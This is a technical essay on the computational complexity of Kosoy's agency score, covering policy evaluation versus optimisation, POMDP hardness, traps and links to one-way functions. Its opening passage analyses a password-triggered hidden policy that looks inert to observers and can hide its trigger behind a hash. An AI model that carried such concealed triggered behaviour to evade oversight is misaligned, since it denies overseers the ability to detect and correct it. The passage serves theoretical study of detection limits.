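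An observer who can put the policy in any situation still has to find the password. Every wrong first number leads to the same zeros, so a failed query rules out only that number, and the observer can't do better than to try numbers from a list fixed in advance. If all passwords are equally likely, q queries succeed with probability q/2⁶⁴, and finding the password takes about 2⁶³ queries on average, or about 290,000 years at a million queries a second. Each extra bit in the password doubles the time and lowers the score by only one bit. Until the observer finds the password, the policy looks the same as one that answers zero forever, whose score is close to zero.

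In 2020 Kosoy listed the open problem of how much computation it takes to evaluate the score, either by querying the policy or from a program that implements it. For queries, the password example shows that the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the length of the trigger, even if the observer only wants to distinguish a score of about zero from one of several thousand.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a similar game in which an agent has to learn a password. The agent types each guess one bit at a time and finds out only after the last bit whether it was right. A wrong guess sends the agent back to the start, and only the right password brings a reward. Learning an n-bit password takes about 2ⁿ attempts, although the rules are short and the agent can get from any position to any other in about 2n steps. Kosoy uses the game to show that short rules and short paths can't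 by themselves limit how much an agent loses while it learns. An observer of the factoring policy is in the same position as the agent, with the policy in place of the box.

Methods that use only a recorded trajectory are worse at detecting a hidden policy because they can't test the system on other inputs. Orseau and colleagues judge a system from a single trajectory, so a policy still waiting for its password would look like a very simple device.

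Someone who read this program would find the code for factoring and could ask what it was for, but they might not learn when it runs, because the program could store a hash of the password instead of the password itself. In general, the behaviour that gives a policy its score need not correspond to a recognisable piece of code.

Kosoy sees the lack of access to a complete policy as a major problem for her plan to have an AI infer a person's goals. Watching people, she writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, doesn't show what they would do in situations that never arise. She hopes to look for agents among the computations that the universe runs, which would avoid queries altogether. Each program would specify all its responses, including those to passwords that nobody ever enters.

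## Evaluating a policy against finding the best one

Factoring a number seems to be much harder than checking the factors, and the score that counts computation depends on gaps of this kind. Planning theorists have long studied how much harder it is to find the best policy for a goal and a set of beliefs than to work out how well a given policy does. The difference depends mainly on what the agent can see and how compact the description of the environment is. In some settings, finding the best policy takes hardly more work than evaluating a given one, and in others no program can find it.

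### The cost of evaluating a policy

Evaluating a policy means finding its expected utility. The table for the lever box gives exact values, calculated by summing over every history the policy could lead to. The number of histories doubles with each press, from eight for three presses to about a million for twenty and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Often the expected utility can be found without listing every history. The stay-or-leave policy depends only on the last lever and the lamp, so one can track just four probabilities, one for each combination of make and last lever, and update them after every press.

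Even without a shortcut, one can estimate a policy's expected utility by simulating it in the environment many times and averaging the utilities. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of n runs is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, about 18,400 runs are enough, regardless of the game's length or the environment's complexity. In a game of a hundred presses, that means simulating about 1.8 million presses instead of going through 10³⁰ histories. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs.

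Estimating the values of two billion policies, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01, takes about 126,000 runs of each policy. That is only roughly seven times as many runs as a single policy would need on its own, so the main difficulty is the number of policies.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. Their problems have yes-or-no answers, so the planning question becomes whether any policy has an expected utility of at least some given number. As Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out, finding the best policy can't be easier than this. Five classes matter here:

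- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- NP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps or 2 to the power of n³.
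- NEXP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. Most of them believe that P also differs from NP, but nobody has proved this, or even that P differs from PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if a fast program can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. Hardness concerns the worst cases, so many cases of a hard problem may be easy.

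### Visible states

The gap between evaluating a policy and finding the best one is smallest when the agent can observe the full state of its environment. Theorists model this case as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.

Consider a lever box that can wear out, with a label that always shows whether it is fresh or worn. In a fresh box, the left lever always lights the lamp but wears the box out half the time, while the right lever lights the lamp half the time and does no damage. A worn box never lights. Pressing right repairs it, and pressing left does nothing. Let γ be 0.9. The policy "left when fresh, right when worn" has a value F from a fresh box and W from a worn one, where

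F = 1 + 0.9 × (F/2 + W/2) and W = 0.9 × F.

The solution is F = 6.90 and W = 6.21. A process with a thousand states gives a thousand linear equations in a thousand unknowns, which a computer can solve easily.

To find the best policy, we replace the equations with inequalities. For each state and each action, the value of the state must be at least the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state. The smallest numbers that satisfy all the inequalities are the values under the best policy. Finding them is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. For the worn box, the smallest numbers are again 6.90 and 6.21, so the policy is optimal.

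With a thousand states and ten actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that choose by the current state alone, but finding the best one doesn't require checking them all. According to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), one round of a standard method for infinite-horizon discounted problems takes on the order of |S|²|A| + |S|³ operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The second term is the work of solving the equations for one policy, and in this example it is a hundred times the first. One round of improvement therefore takes hardly more work than evaluating a single policy. The number of rounds is also polynomial, and Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that for a fixed discount factor it depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

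Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for a Markov decision process is P-complete. Splitting the work among many processors therefore probably won't speed it up dramatically, although it will if the transitions involve no chance.

A long game can make the best action hard to find. A horizon of 10³⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write down, and the best action may depend on how many steps remain. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that finding the best action is EXP-hard when the input gives the horizon in this short form.

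### Hidden states

In the original lever box, the agent never sees which make it has. This is a partially observed process, in which each observation gives only some evidence about the state. The agent's best action can then depend on everything it has seen.

A policy that doesn't randomise can be drawn as a tree, with one choice for the first press, two for the second (one for each state of the lamp), four for the third, and so on. For a game of T presses, the tree contains 2ᵀ − 1 choices, so with two levers there are 2^(2ᵀ − 1) possible trees.

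| Presses | Choices in each tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2³¹, about two billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³, about 10³⁰⁸ |

Evaluating a tree takes time proportional to its size, at least when there are few hidden states. A search for the best tree can work backwards from the last press instead of trying every tree. It also needs very little memory, because it can explore one branch at a time and discard each branch afterwards. This is why the problem is in PSPACE when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the input. But the search time still grows with the number of full sequences of presses and lamps, which is 4¹⁰, or about a million, for ten presses and about 10³⁰ for fifty.

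Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general unless P equals PSPACE.

### Turning a formula into a lever box

A logical formula can show where the difficulty comes from. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a whole formula true, and it is complete for NP. Take the formula

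(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

It has three clauses, one in each pair of brackets. There are three kinds of box, one for each clause, and the agent's prior gives each kind a weight of 1/3. The agent presses three times to set x, y and z in turn, where left means true and right means false. The lamp stays dark during these presses. After the third press, it stays lit forever if the presses made the box's clause true, and dark forever otherwise. The utility is 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one.

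The agent learns nothing before its last press, so a policy that doesn't randomise is a list of three presses. Its expected utility is the share of clauses that the presses make true. "Left, right, left" makes all three clauses true and gets 1, while "Left, left, left" fails the third clause and gets 2/3. If no list of presses satisfies a formula with m clauses, no policy, randomised or not, can get more than 1 − 1/m.

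A computer can build these boxes quickly for any formula. Each state records only which variable comes next and whether an earlier press already made the box's clause true, so a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses needs about 600,000 states. Evaluating a list of presses takes one run through each of the 1,000 kinds of box, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible lists. A fast method for finding the best list would also decide satisfiability, and so would solve every problem in NP quickly.

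The problem can become as hard as any in PSPACE if the box sets some of the variables. Suppose a coin toss sets y, and the agent sees the result before setting z. An expected utility of 1 now requires a choice of x such that, for either value of y, some choice of z makes the formula true. No such x exists here, because the agent fails one clause whenever y has the same value as x, so its highest possible expected utility is 5/6. Deciding the truth of formulas with many such alternations is PSPACE-complete, and an agent that replies to every sequence of coin tosses may need a huge tree of choices rather than a short list.

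With alternations, the loss can be too small to detect by sampling. If the box chooses 40 variables and there are 1,000 clauses, the agent may lose only one part in 10¹⁵ when the formula is false. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that some hardness results for partially observed processes still hold when errors are allowed, but this reduction alone does not establish such a result.

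### Policies with little or no memory

The agent could settle for the best policy of a simpler kind, such as a memoryless policy, which looks only at the latest observation and perhaps the clock. For ten presses of the lever box, there are 2¹⁹ policies that use the lamp and the clock, compared with 2¹⁰²³ policy trees. Evaluating one of these memoryless policies exactly is easy, because it only requires updating the probabilities of the hidden states after each press.

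Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, as Michael Littman proved in 1994. In the box built from a formula, the best policy is a list of presses in a fixed order, so it depends only on the clock. If the box also displayed the number of the next variable, the policy could use that number instead of the clock, and the clause would remain hidden. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report that the problem is NP-complete for policies that may use the clock, in every type of partially observed process they consider.

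A policy can also be a small circuit that reads the whole history, and exact evaluation then becomes hard too. Suppose a box shows the agent 300 coin tosses, and the agent then presses a lever. The left lever always lights the lamp, and the right lever never does. A policy presses left if the tosses satisfy some formula and right if they don't. Its expected utility is the share of all 2³⁰⁰ sequences that satisfy the formula, and nobody knows a fast way to count them. The best policy for this box is to always press left, so exact evaluation is harder than optimisation here, although 18,400 runs give a good estimate of a policy's expected utility.

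Counting problems like this one belong to the class PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP question is whether more than half of all sequences of coin tosses make a given program answer yes. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that evaluating a small policy in a partially observed process is complete for PP. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems where one can guess a solution and then use answers to PP questions to check it. If a small error in the expected utility is acceptable, sampling can replace the PP question, and almost all the difficulty of finding a good policy is then in guessing it.

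### Compact descriptions

The descriptions so far have listed every state. A machine with 1,000 on/off switches has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but a small circuit can describe how each switch changes. Kosoy's utilities and environments are automata described by circuits of this kind, so results about compact descriptions apply to her definition more directly than results about descriptions that list every state.

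Even an agent that sees every switch then faces a hard problem, because the linear program has an inequality for each state and action. If the number of steps is at most about the length of the description, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is PSPACE-complete, according to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011). For very compact descriptions, Martin Mundhenk and colleagues state in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) that no algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

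Finding the best policy can be hard even in a simple environment. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a process whose state contains a formula, the values the agent has chosen so far and its position in the list of variables. The process is fully observable and deterministic, and very shallow circuits can compute both the next state and the reward. Yet the best first action depends on whether the formula is satisfiable, so computing the best policy is NP-hard. As in the factoring box, the agent observes the problem it has to solve, so a policy can't store a single answer.

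A policy that is hard to find may still have a small circuit, so the same 2011 paper on succinct policies treats circuit size as a separate question. It proves that some compactly described processes have no good policy with a polynomial-size circuit, unless a widely believed separation between complexity classes above NP is false.

Evaluation also gets harder when the description is compact, because a policy can lead to exponentially many states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* studies both testing a plan and finding one, and introduces a problem that combines the two. The input is a formula in which some variables represent the planner's choices and the rest represent chance. The question is whether some setting of the choice variables makes the formula true for most settings of the chance variables. Testing a given plan means counting the chance settings that make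 the formula true, and finding a plan adds a search over the choices. Plans that loop can be even harder to evaluate, because they may run for exponentially many steps before they stop, which is too long to simulate even once.

### Several agents and endless play

Two agents that share a goal but receive separate observations have a harder problem than one agent. Bernstein and colleagues prove that finding their best joint policy is NEXP-complete, even if the number of steps is less than the number of states. Since P differs from NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of this problem.

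Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle, which gives a set of tile types, rules about which types may lie next to each other, and the width of a square board. A width of a million takes only 20 bits to write down, although the board has a trillion squares. The process picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, who must name a tile for it. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules, and if both agents get the same square, they must name the same tile. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the only way to avoid every penalty is to agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board.

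A single agent's search can go through its tree one branch at a time. This fails for two agents, because what one agent does after a given history must suit everything the other might have seen. The known upper bound comes from guessing both policies in full and then evaluating them. Writing the policies down takes exponential time, and so does evaluating them. If the two policies are small circuits, simulating a run takes little time, but each run tests only one pair of squares. On the million-wide board, any particular pair that would reveal a single wrong tile comes up about once in 10²⁴ runs.

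Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that planning is undecidable when states are hidden and play never ends. No program can always tell whether some policy has an expected utility above a given number, even with discounting. Evaluating a given policy is still easy if the policy is a finite automaton, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each pair of a hidden state and a memory state.

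Discounting makes the gap smaller than it sounds, because only the exact comparison is undecidable. A program can ignore the distant future and still come within any chosen margin of the best policy. It would eventually finish, though it would usually take far too long.

Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible, so researchers look for special cases. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) considers processes in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. For these processes, an algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability of ever reaching a target state, to any precision. It takes triply exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, and nobody knows whether a faster one exists.

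### Irreversible actions

An agent with a prior over several possible environments faces a partially observed process, because the true environment is part of the hidden state. In *computational complexity of rl with traps*, Kosoy asked how hard it is to find such an agent's best (Bayes-optimal) policy. A trap is a transition that the agent can't undo.

Without traps, Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, does almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy in the long run. Early mistakes matter little to a patient agent, because it can always recover from them. Each time the agent picks a hypothesis, it only has to plan for a single known environment. This planning takes polynomial time if all the hypotheses are explicit lists of states.

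Kosoy notes that when there are traps, posterior sampling is more or less guaranteed to fall into one eventually. Earlier results showed that finding an exactly Bayes-optimal policy is hard when the environments involve chance, but she wanted to know whether some other fast method could come close. An answer she later linked to settles most of the question. The problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, and unless P equals NP, no fast method can in general guarantee an error much smaller than 1 divided by the number of hypotheses.

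The boxes built from a formula show why. Each kind of box is a deterministic hypothesis, and the lamp's final state is permanent, so the agent has one chance to find presses that work for every clause. Determining whether the formula is satisfiable requires distinguishing an expected utility of 1 from one of 1 − 1/m. Posterior sampling would pick one clause, make it true, and leave the others to chance.

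The box could instead restart after showing the result and keep the same clause. If each clause has three different variables, random presses make the clause true seven times in eight. The agent can press at random until the lamp lights, which takes 8/7 rounds on average, and then repeat that round's presses forever, so it never has to find out whether the whole formula is satisfiable.

A trap by itself doesn't make planning hard, though. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments, where action A leads permanently to a good state in one and a bad state in the other, and action B does the reverse. No agent can learn which environment it is in before acting irreversibly, so none can guarantee a good result. But the Bayes-optimal choice is trivially whichever action is more likely to lead to the good state. The computation becomes hard when one irreversible plan has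 to work well under many hypotheses.

Kosoy writes that the problem is NP-hard "even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses", but for the problem to be hard, that number has to grow with the size of the problem, as the number of clauses does. Suppose there are k deterministic hypotheses with 1,000 states each. After any sequence of actions, the agent only needs to know which state each hypothesis would be in and which hypotheses the observations have ruled out. That makes at most 1,001ᵏ combinations, and the agent can plan over them as if they were visible states. Three hypotheses give about a billion combinations, which is manageable, but thirty give about 10⁹⁰.

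A related result allows randomness and assumes no prior over environments. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, judge a strategy by its probability of success in the worst of several environments. They prove that deciding whether this probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 is PSPACE-complete in general, but in P for any fixed number of environments. Brunskill also reports that the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed efficiently in many learning problems when the set of possible worlds is finite.

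Assuming that every action is reversible also restores tractability, but Kosoy doesn't consider the assumption realistic, since an agent can't undo a jump off a cliff. She adds that the known tractable priors usually don't favour simple hypotheses and can't express sophisticated models of the world. The priors in her definitions do both, so these methods don't apply to them.

### Informative observations

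Planning with hidden states can also become easier if the agent gets good evidence often enough. The simplest case is a process that reveals its exact state with some fixed probability at each step and otherwise shows nothing. Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in this case is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete. The policy needs to depend only on the last revealed state, when it was revealed, and the current time. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, such a policy fits in a table of about five million entries, which a computer can evaluate quickly.

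The problem is still hard even if the agent sees the state half the time, and the proof relies on the case where the agent never sees it. To maximize expected utility, the agent must also choose the right presses for that case, which requires solving a satisfiability problem. If the process can also give partial clues, the problem is again PSPACE-hard, for the same reason. But over 100 steps, the probability of never seeing the state is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an agent that ignored this case would lose almost no expected utility.

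Approximate planning can be much easier than exact planning. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a process ρ-decodable if there is a rule for guessing the hidden state from the current observation alone that is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. A process that reveals its state half the time is ½-decodable, so even when it is PSPACE-hard to solve exactly, it can be much easier to solve approximately. The lever box is 0.8-decodable if each observation includes the last lever used. The rule is to guess "left-handed" when the left lever lights the lamp or the right lever doesn't, and "right-handed" otherwise.

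Their algorithm relies on long runs of wrong guesses being unlikely. With ρ = ½, the chance of 20 wrong guesses in a row is about one in a million. If the agent knew when the last correct guess happened, it could forget everything earlier and work out its beliefs from the actions and observations since then. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability that the last correct guess happened at each of the last 20 or so steps, along with the recent history. After some rounding, there are few enough of these summaries for the algorithm to plan over them by working backwards.

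The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows like a logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of 1,000, a typical quasipolynomial is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for the exponential 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A running time of 10³⁰ is still hardly practical, but quasipolynomials grow much more slowly than exponentials. Dobson and colleagues extend 2022 work by Noah Golowich and others, which required any two different beliefs about the state to predict noticeably different observations. That condition implies decodability, but checking how strongly it holds is NP-hard, whereas a linear program can find the largest possible ρ in polynomial time.

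The boxes built from a formula are far from decodable. All m kinds look the same until the final press, so any rule for guessing the clause is right with probability at most 1/m for at least one kind. The exponent in the running time contains 1/ρ, so the guarantee becomes useless as m grows. Delayed observations can have a similar effect. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) cites a proof that planning is NP-hard in general if observations reach the agent after a constant delay.

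Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve much on quasipolynomial time, even when the observations are informative and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, even for formulas with three variables in each clause.

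## Which hardness assumptions give a policy a high score

Nobody can prove that a perfect factoring policy has a high score, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. If a box shows logical formulas instead of products, we can work out exactly what we would have to prove.

### Satisfying every formula

At each step, the box shows a random Boolean formula written in n bits. The agent sets each variable to true or false, and gets 1 if this makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. Some formulas can't be satisfied, but a perfect policy satisfies all the others. There is one such box for each n, so we can ask how the perfect policy's score, relative to this goal and these beliefs, grows with n.

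The score is O(log n), meaning that it stays below some fixed multiple of log n for every n, exactly if P = NP. Kosoy doesn't state this equivalence, and the derivation here is not hers. It needs three assumptions:

- Every n-bit formula has a positive probability.
- Each doubling of the time needed to produce a circuit adds a positive number of bits to C, and space adds nothing. (A circuit with polynomially many gates can be polynomially deep, so any charge for depth could exceed every multiple of log n.)
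- The agent's beliefs cost O(log n) bits.

The third assumption holds if a prior's penalty is its own C, since a short program can write out the circuit for this box once it knows n. It fails for the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because the prior would then have to include ζ0, and a rival could miss a formula and make up the loss in the ζ0 part. Preventing this would require giving ζ0 a weight below about 2⁻ⁿ, which would add n bits to the penalty.

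The utility also takes only O(log n) bits, because checking a setting requires polynomially many gates and the logarithm of a polynomial in n is O(log n).

Suppose first that P = NP. Then a fast program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable and, if it is, find values that satisfy it. The program sets the first variable to true, checks whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable, switches the variable to false if not, and moves on to the next. A formula with 300 variables takes about 300 checks. A fixed program can turn this procedure into a circuit for n-bit formulas given only n, which takes about log n bits to specify. The perfect policy's C is therefore O(log n), and so is its score, which can't exceed C.

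Now suppose that the score is O(log n) for every n. The utility and the prior cost O(log n), so the cheapest policy that matches the perfect one has a C of at most k log₂ n for some fixed number k. We don't know which policy this is, but we can still use it to decide whether a formula is satisfiable:

1. List all programs of up to k log₂ n bits. There are fewer than 2nᵏ.
2. Run each for as long as a C of k log₂ n allows. At 1 bit per doubling, this is nᵏ steps.
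3. If a program outputs a circuit, feed it the formula and use the utility to check the setting it returns.
4. If a setting passes, the formula is satisfiable. If none does, it is unsatisfiable, because one of these circuits belongs to a policy that never misses a satisfiable formula.

A policy may toss coins, but a perfect one must succeed however they land, so the procedure can treat every toss as heads. All this takes polynomial time, so P = NP. (Polynomial time can still be hopeless in practice. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the procedure takes around 10⁶⁰ steps.)

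C also counts the time taken to produce the circuit, which matters here. If C counted only gates, a short program could search for the smallest correct circuit for any length of time without increasing C. The score would then be O(log n) if and only if satisfiability has polynomial-size circuits. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does, but this is a different question from whether P = NP.

So a proof that these perfect policies score more than every multiple of log n would also prove that P ≠ NP. Kosoy says that her requirement sometimes holds because optimising can take much more computation than evaluating. For goals of this kind, that is therefore a conjecture. Results may be easier to prove for goals that take exponentially many steps to play out, because P is known to differ from EXP.

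P ≠ NP alone would imply only that, for each multiple of log n, the score exceeds that multiple for infinitely many n, which does not guarantee large scores. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies much faster growth, in proportion to the number of variables, at least for infinitely many sizes. The score can't grow faster than that, because a policy can always try every setting of the variables. With 300 variables and a penalty of 100 bits for each doubling of gates or steps, this adds about 60,000 bits.

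### Formulas that are hard on average

The equivalence concerns perfect policies, which must be right on every formula, whereas expected utility is an average over formulas. P ≠ NP means that every fast program fails on some formulas, but those formulas could be extremely rare. A policy that fails on one formula in a million loses at most a millionth of its expected utility. Matching that policy might therefore take little compute, even if matching the perfect policy takes a great deal.

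Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give an example of a distribution that is easy in this sense, which consists of random formulas with three variables in each clause and 1,000 times as many clauses as variables. Nearly all of these formulas are unsatisfiable, so an agent that answers at random does almost exactly as well as a perfect one. With 300 variables, the chance that any assignment satisfies the formula is less than 10^−17,000.

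It may still be hard to be certain that such a formula is unsatisfiable. Complexity theorists distinguish programs that may give a few wrong answers from errorless ones, which may occasionally answer "don't know" but are never wrong. A program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is a good one of the first type for these formulas. Nobody knows whether a fast errorless program exists, and a conjecture by Uriel Feige implies that none does. Kosoy's score depends only on how much utility a policy gets, so a rival that sometimes errs without warning is good enough.

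Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard the problems in NP are. The right-hand column gives the consequences for goals whose rewards can be computed, and whose environments can be simulated, in polynomial time. "Low" means O(log n), and "near-perfect" means within 1/nᵏ of the best expected utility, for any fixed k.

| World | Hardness of NP | Scores |
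|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equivalent in practice | low for every policy |
| Heuristica | hard in the worst case, easy on average | can be high for perfect policies, low for some near-perfect ones |
| Pessiland | hard on average, but no one-way functions | can be high for all near-perfect policies |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions, but no public-key cryptography | can be high for any policy with a noticeable chance of success |
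| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography | as in Minicrypt |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to set a problem that the young Gauss can't solve. In Heuristica such problems exist, but finding them is intractable. Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss more than a day. A box that shows hard formulas has the same difficulty finding them, and the time it spends counts towards the time needed to compute the agent's beliefs.

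In Pessiland, it is easy to generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions. This makes no difference to the score, because the utility function can check the agent's proposed assignment without a satisfying one being known in advance. High scores for near-perfect policies therefore require weaker hardness assumptions than cryptography does.

Cryptography needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. In Liu and Pass's definition, a fast program, even a randomized one, has less than a 1/nᵏ chance of finding an input that produces a given output, for any fixed k, once the input size n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Kabanets and Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, point out that no such function exists if P = NP, because one could guess an input and check it.

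Given a one-way function f, a box can pick a random input x, show the agent f(x), and give a utility of 1 for any input that produces the same output. A perfect policy has an expected utility of 1, but even a policy that succeeds only 1% of the time scores more than any multiple of log n once n is large enough. If its C were at most k log₂ n for infinitely many n, one could run all programs within that bound, check their answers with f, and invert f at least 1% of the time, which is impossible for a one-way function. The weaker assumption P ≠ NP gives a high score only to a perfect policy, and perhaps only at some sizes.

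### One-way functions and short programs

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly if a problem closely related to computing Kosoy's C is "mildly" hard on average. For decades, no natural problem with such an equivalence had been known. The problem is to compute Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a polynomial such as 2n. "Mildly" hard means that, for some fixed k, every fast program gets Kᵗ wrong on at least one in nᵏ of the strings of length n, once n is large.

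One half of the proof uses Kᵗ to build a function that should be hard to invert. The function takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who can invert this function can find Kᵗ(x) for a string x by trying to invert (ℓ, x) for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ℓ for which the inversion succeeds is Kᵗ(x). This works on most random strings, not only on strings the function is likely to produce, because each string comes up as an output often enough.

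The other half uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. One-way functions are enough to build such a generator. The stretched string has a short program, made up of the generator and the seed, while a truly random string almost never does. A fast program that always computed Kᵗ correctly could therefore distinguish the generator's output from random strings. But a program that is only usually correct might fail on exactly these outputs, since they are a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that preserves nearly all the randomness of the seed, which spreads its outputs too widely for a usually correct program to fail on most of them.

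Hardly any 1,000-bit strings have a program much shorter than 1,000 bits, so guessing 1,000 for the length of the shortest program is nearly always right to within about ten bits. But finding the exact length is as hard as breaking cryptography.

We can turn computing Kᵗ into a goal. A box shows the agent n random bits, and the agent replies with a program that must print them within 2n steps. The reward is 1 − ℓ/2n for a working program of ℓ bits and 0 for anything else. A program that contains the string gets a reward of about ½, and the best policy gets only slightly more, since a random string can be compressed by at most a few bits. By Liu and Pass's theorem, one-way functions exist exactly if, for some fixed k, every policy whose reward is within 1/nᵏ of the best has a score above any multiple of log n once n is large. If such a policy had a low score, one could run all policies with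 scores that low, keep the shortest working program, and so compute Kᵗ for nearly every string. Conversely, a fast program that usually finds the shortest program is a policy with a low score and a reward close to the best. Liu and Pass's paper does not state this equivalence for policies, but the equivalence needs only their result for the version of the problem that asks for the program itself.

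*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes later work by Liu and Pass, who found a problem that is NP-complete under randomised reductions and is mildly hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara gave the first characterisation of one-way functions in terms of worst-case hardness. Nobody knows how to take the further step of showing that P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist.

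### Thresholds in performance

A policy's score also depends on how well it performs, but the score doesn't always change gradually with performance. Suppose every clause has exactly three different variables and the agent's reward from the box is proportional to the share of clauses it makes true. Each clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its variables, so a policy that sets every variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. This policy has a very low C, so its score relative to the goal is at most about zero.

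Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for formulas where some setting satisfies every clause. In a formula with a million clauses, coin tosses satisfy about 875,000. A fast program that could guarantee 88% on every satisfiable formula would imply P = NP. If P ≠ NP, the lowest C for a policy that guarantees 7/8 is O(log n), while the lowest C for one that guarantees 88% exceeds any multiple of log n at infinitely many sizes. The earlier procedure also shows this if it keeps the best setting it finds. A slightly better guarantee can therefore require a much higher C, and going from 88% to 100% need not add nearly as much.

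But these guarantees apply to every satisfiable formula, whereas Kosoy's definition compares averages. For random formulas with 300 variables and 300,000 clauses, the chance that some setting of the variables satisfies more than 89.5% of the clauses is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so the coin-tossing policy's average of 87.5% is within two percentage points of the best possible average.

If P ≠ NP, then for any k and infinitely many n there is a satisfiable formula on which every policy with a C of at most k log₂ n stays below 88%. An agent could believe that the box always shows this formula, but describing it would take either many bits or a long search, and both add to the complexity of the beliefs. A rival policy could also store a satisfying setting, which is shorter than the formula. For the jump to appear in the score, the box must use a short, fast program to produce formulas in which it is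 hard to satisfy more than 7/8 of the clauses, which is again an assumption about average-case hardness.

### Universal search

If computing time did not count toward the score, every policy in the formula box would score O(log n), whether or not P = NP. This is because a short program can try every setting, and its description grows only with the number of bits needed to write n.

Leonid Levin's universal search is a less wasteful short program. It runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks every setting they output. This works because an answer is easy to check. If the fastest method for satisfying formulas is a program of 5,000 bits that takes t steps, universal search succeeds within about 2^5,000 × t steps, plus the time for checking, even if nobody has discovered that method. An unsatisfiable formula would keep the search running forever, so a policy needs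 a time limit, after which it can give any answer without losing utility.

Levin's Kt is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Storing the best method takes 5,000 bits, and searching for it adds 5,000 doublings, so Kt is the same for both. With a penalty of 100 bits per doubling, searching adds 500,000 bits, and storing the method is better. With no penalty, searching is always better, and the score no longer reflects the difference between a hard goal and an easy one.

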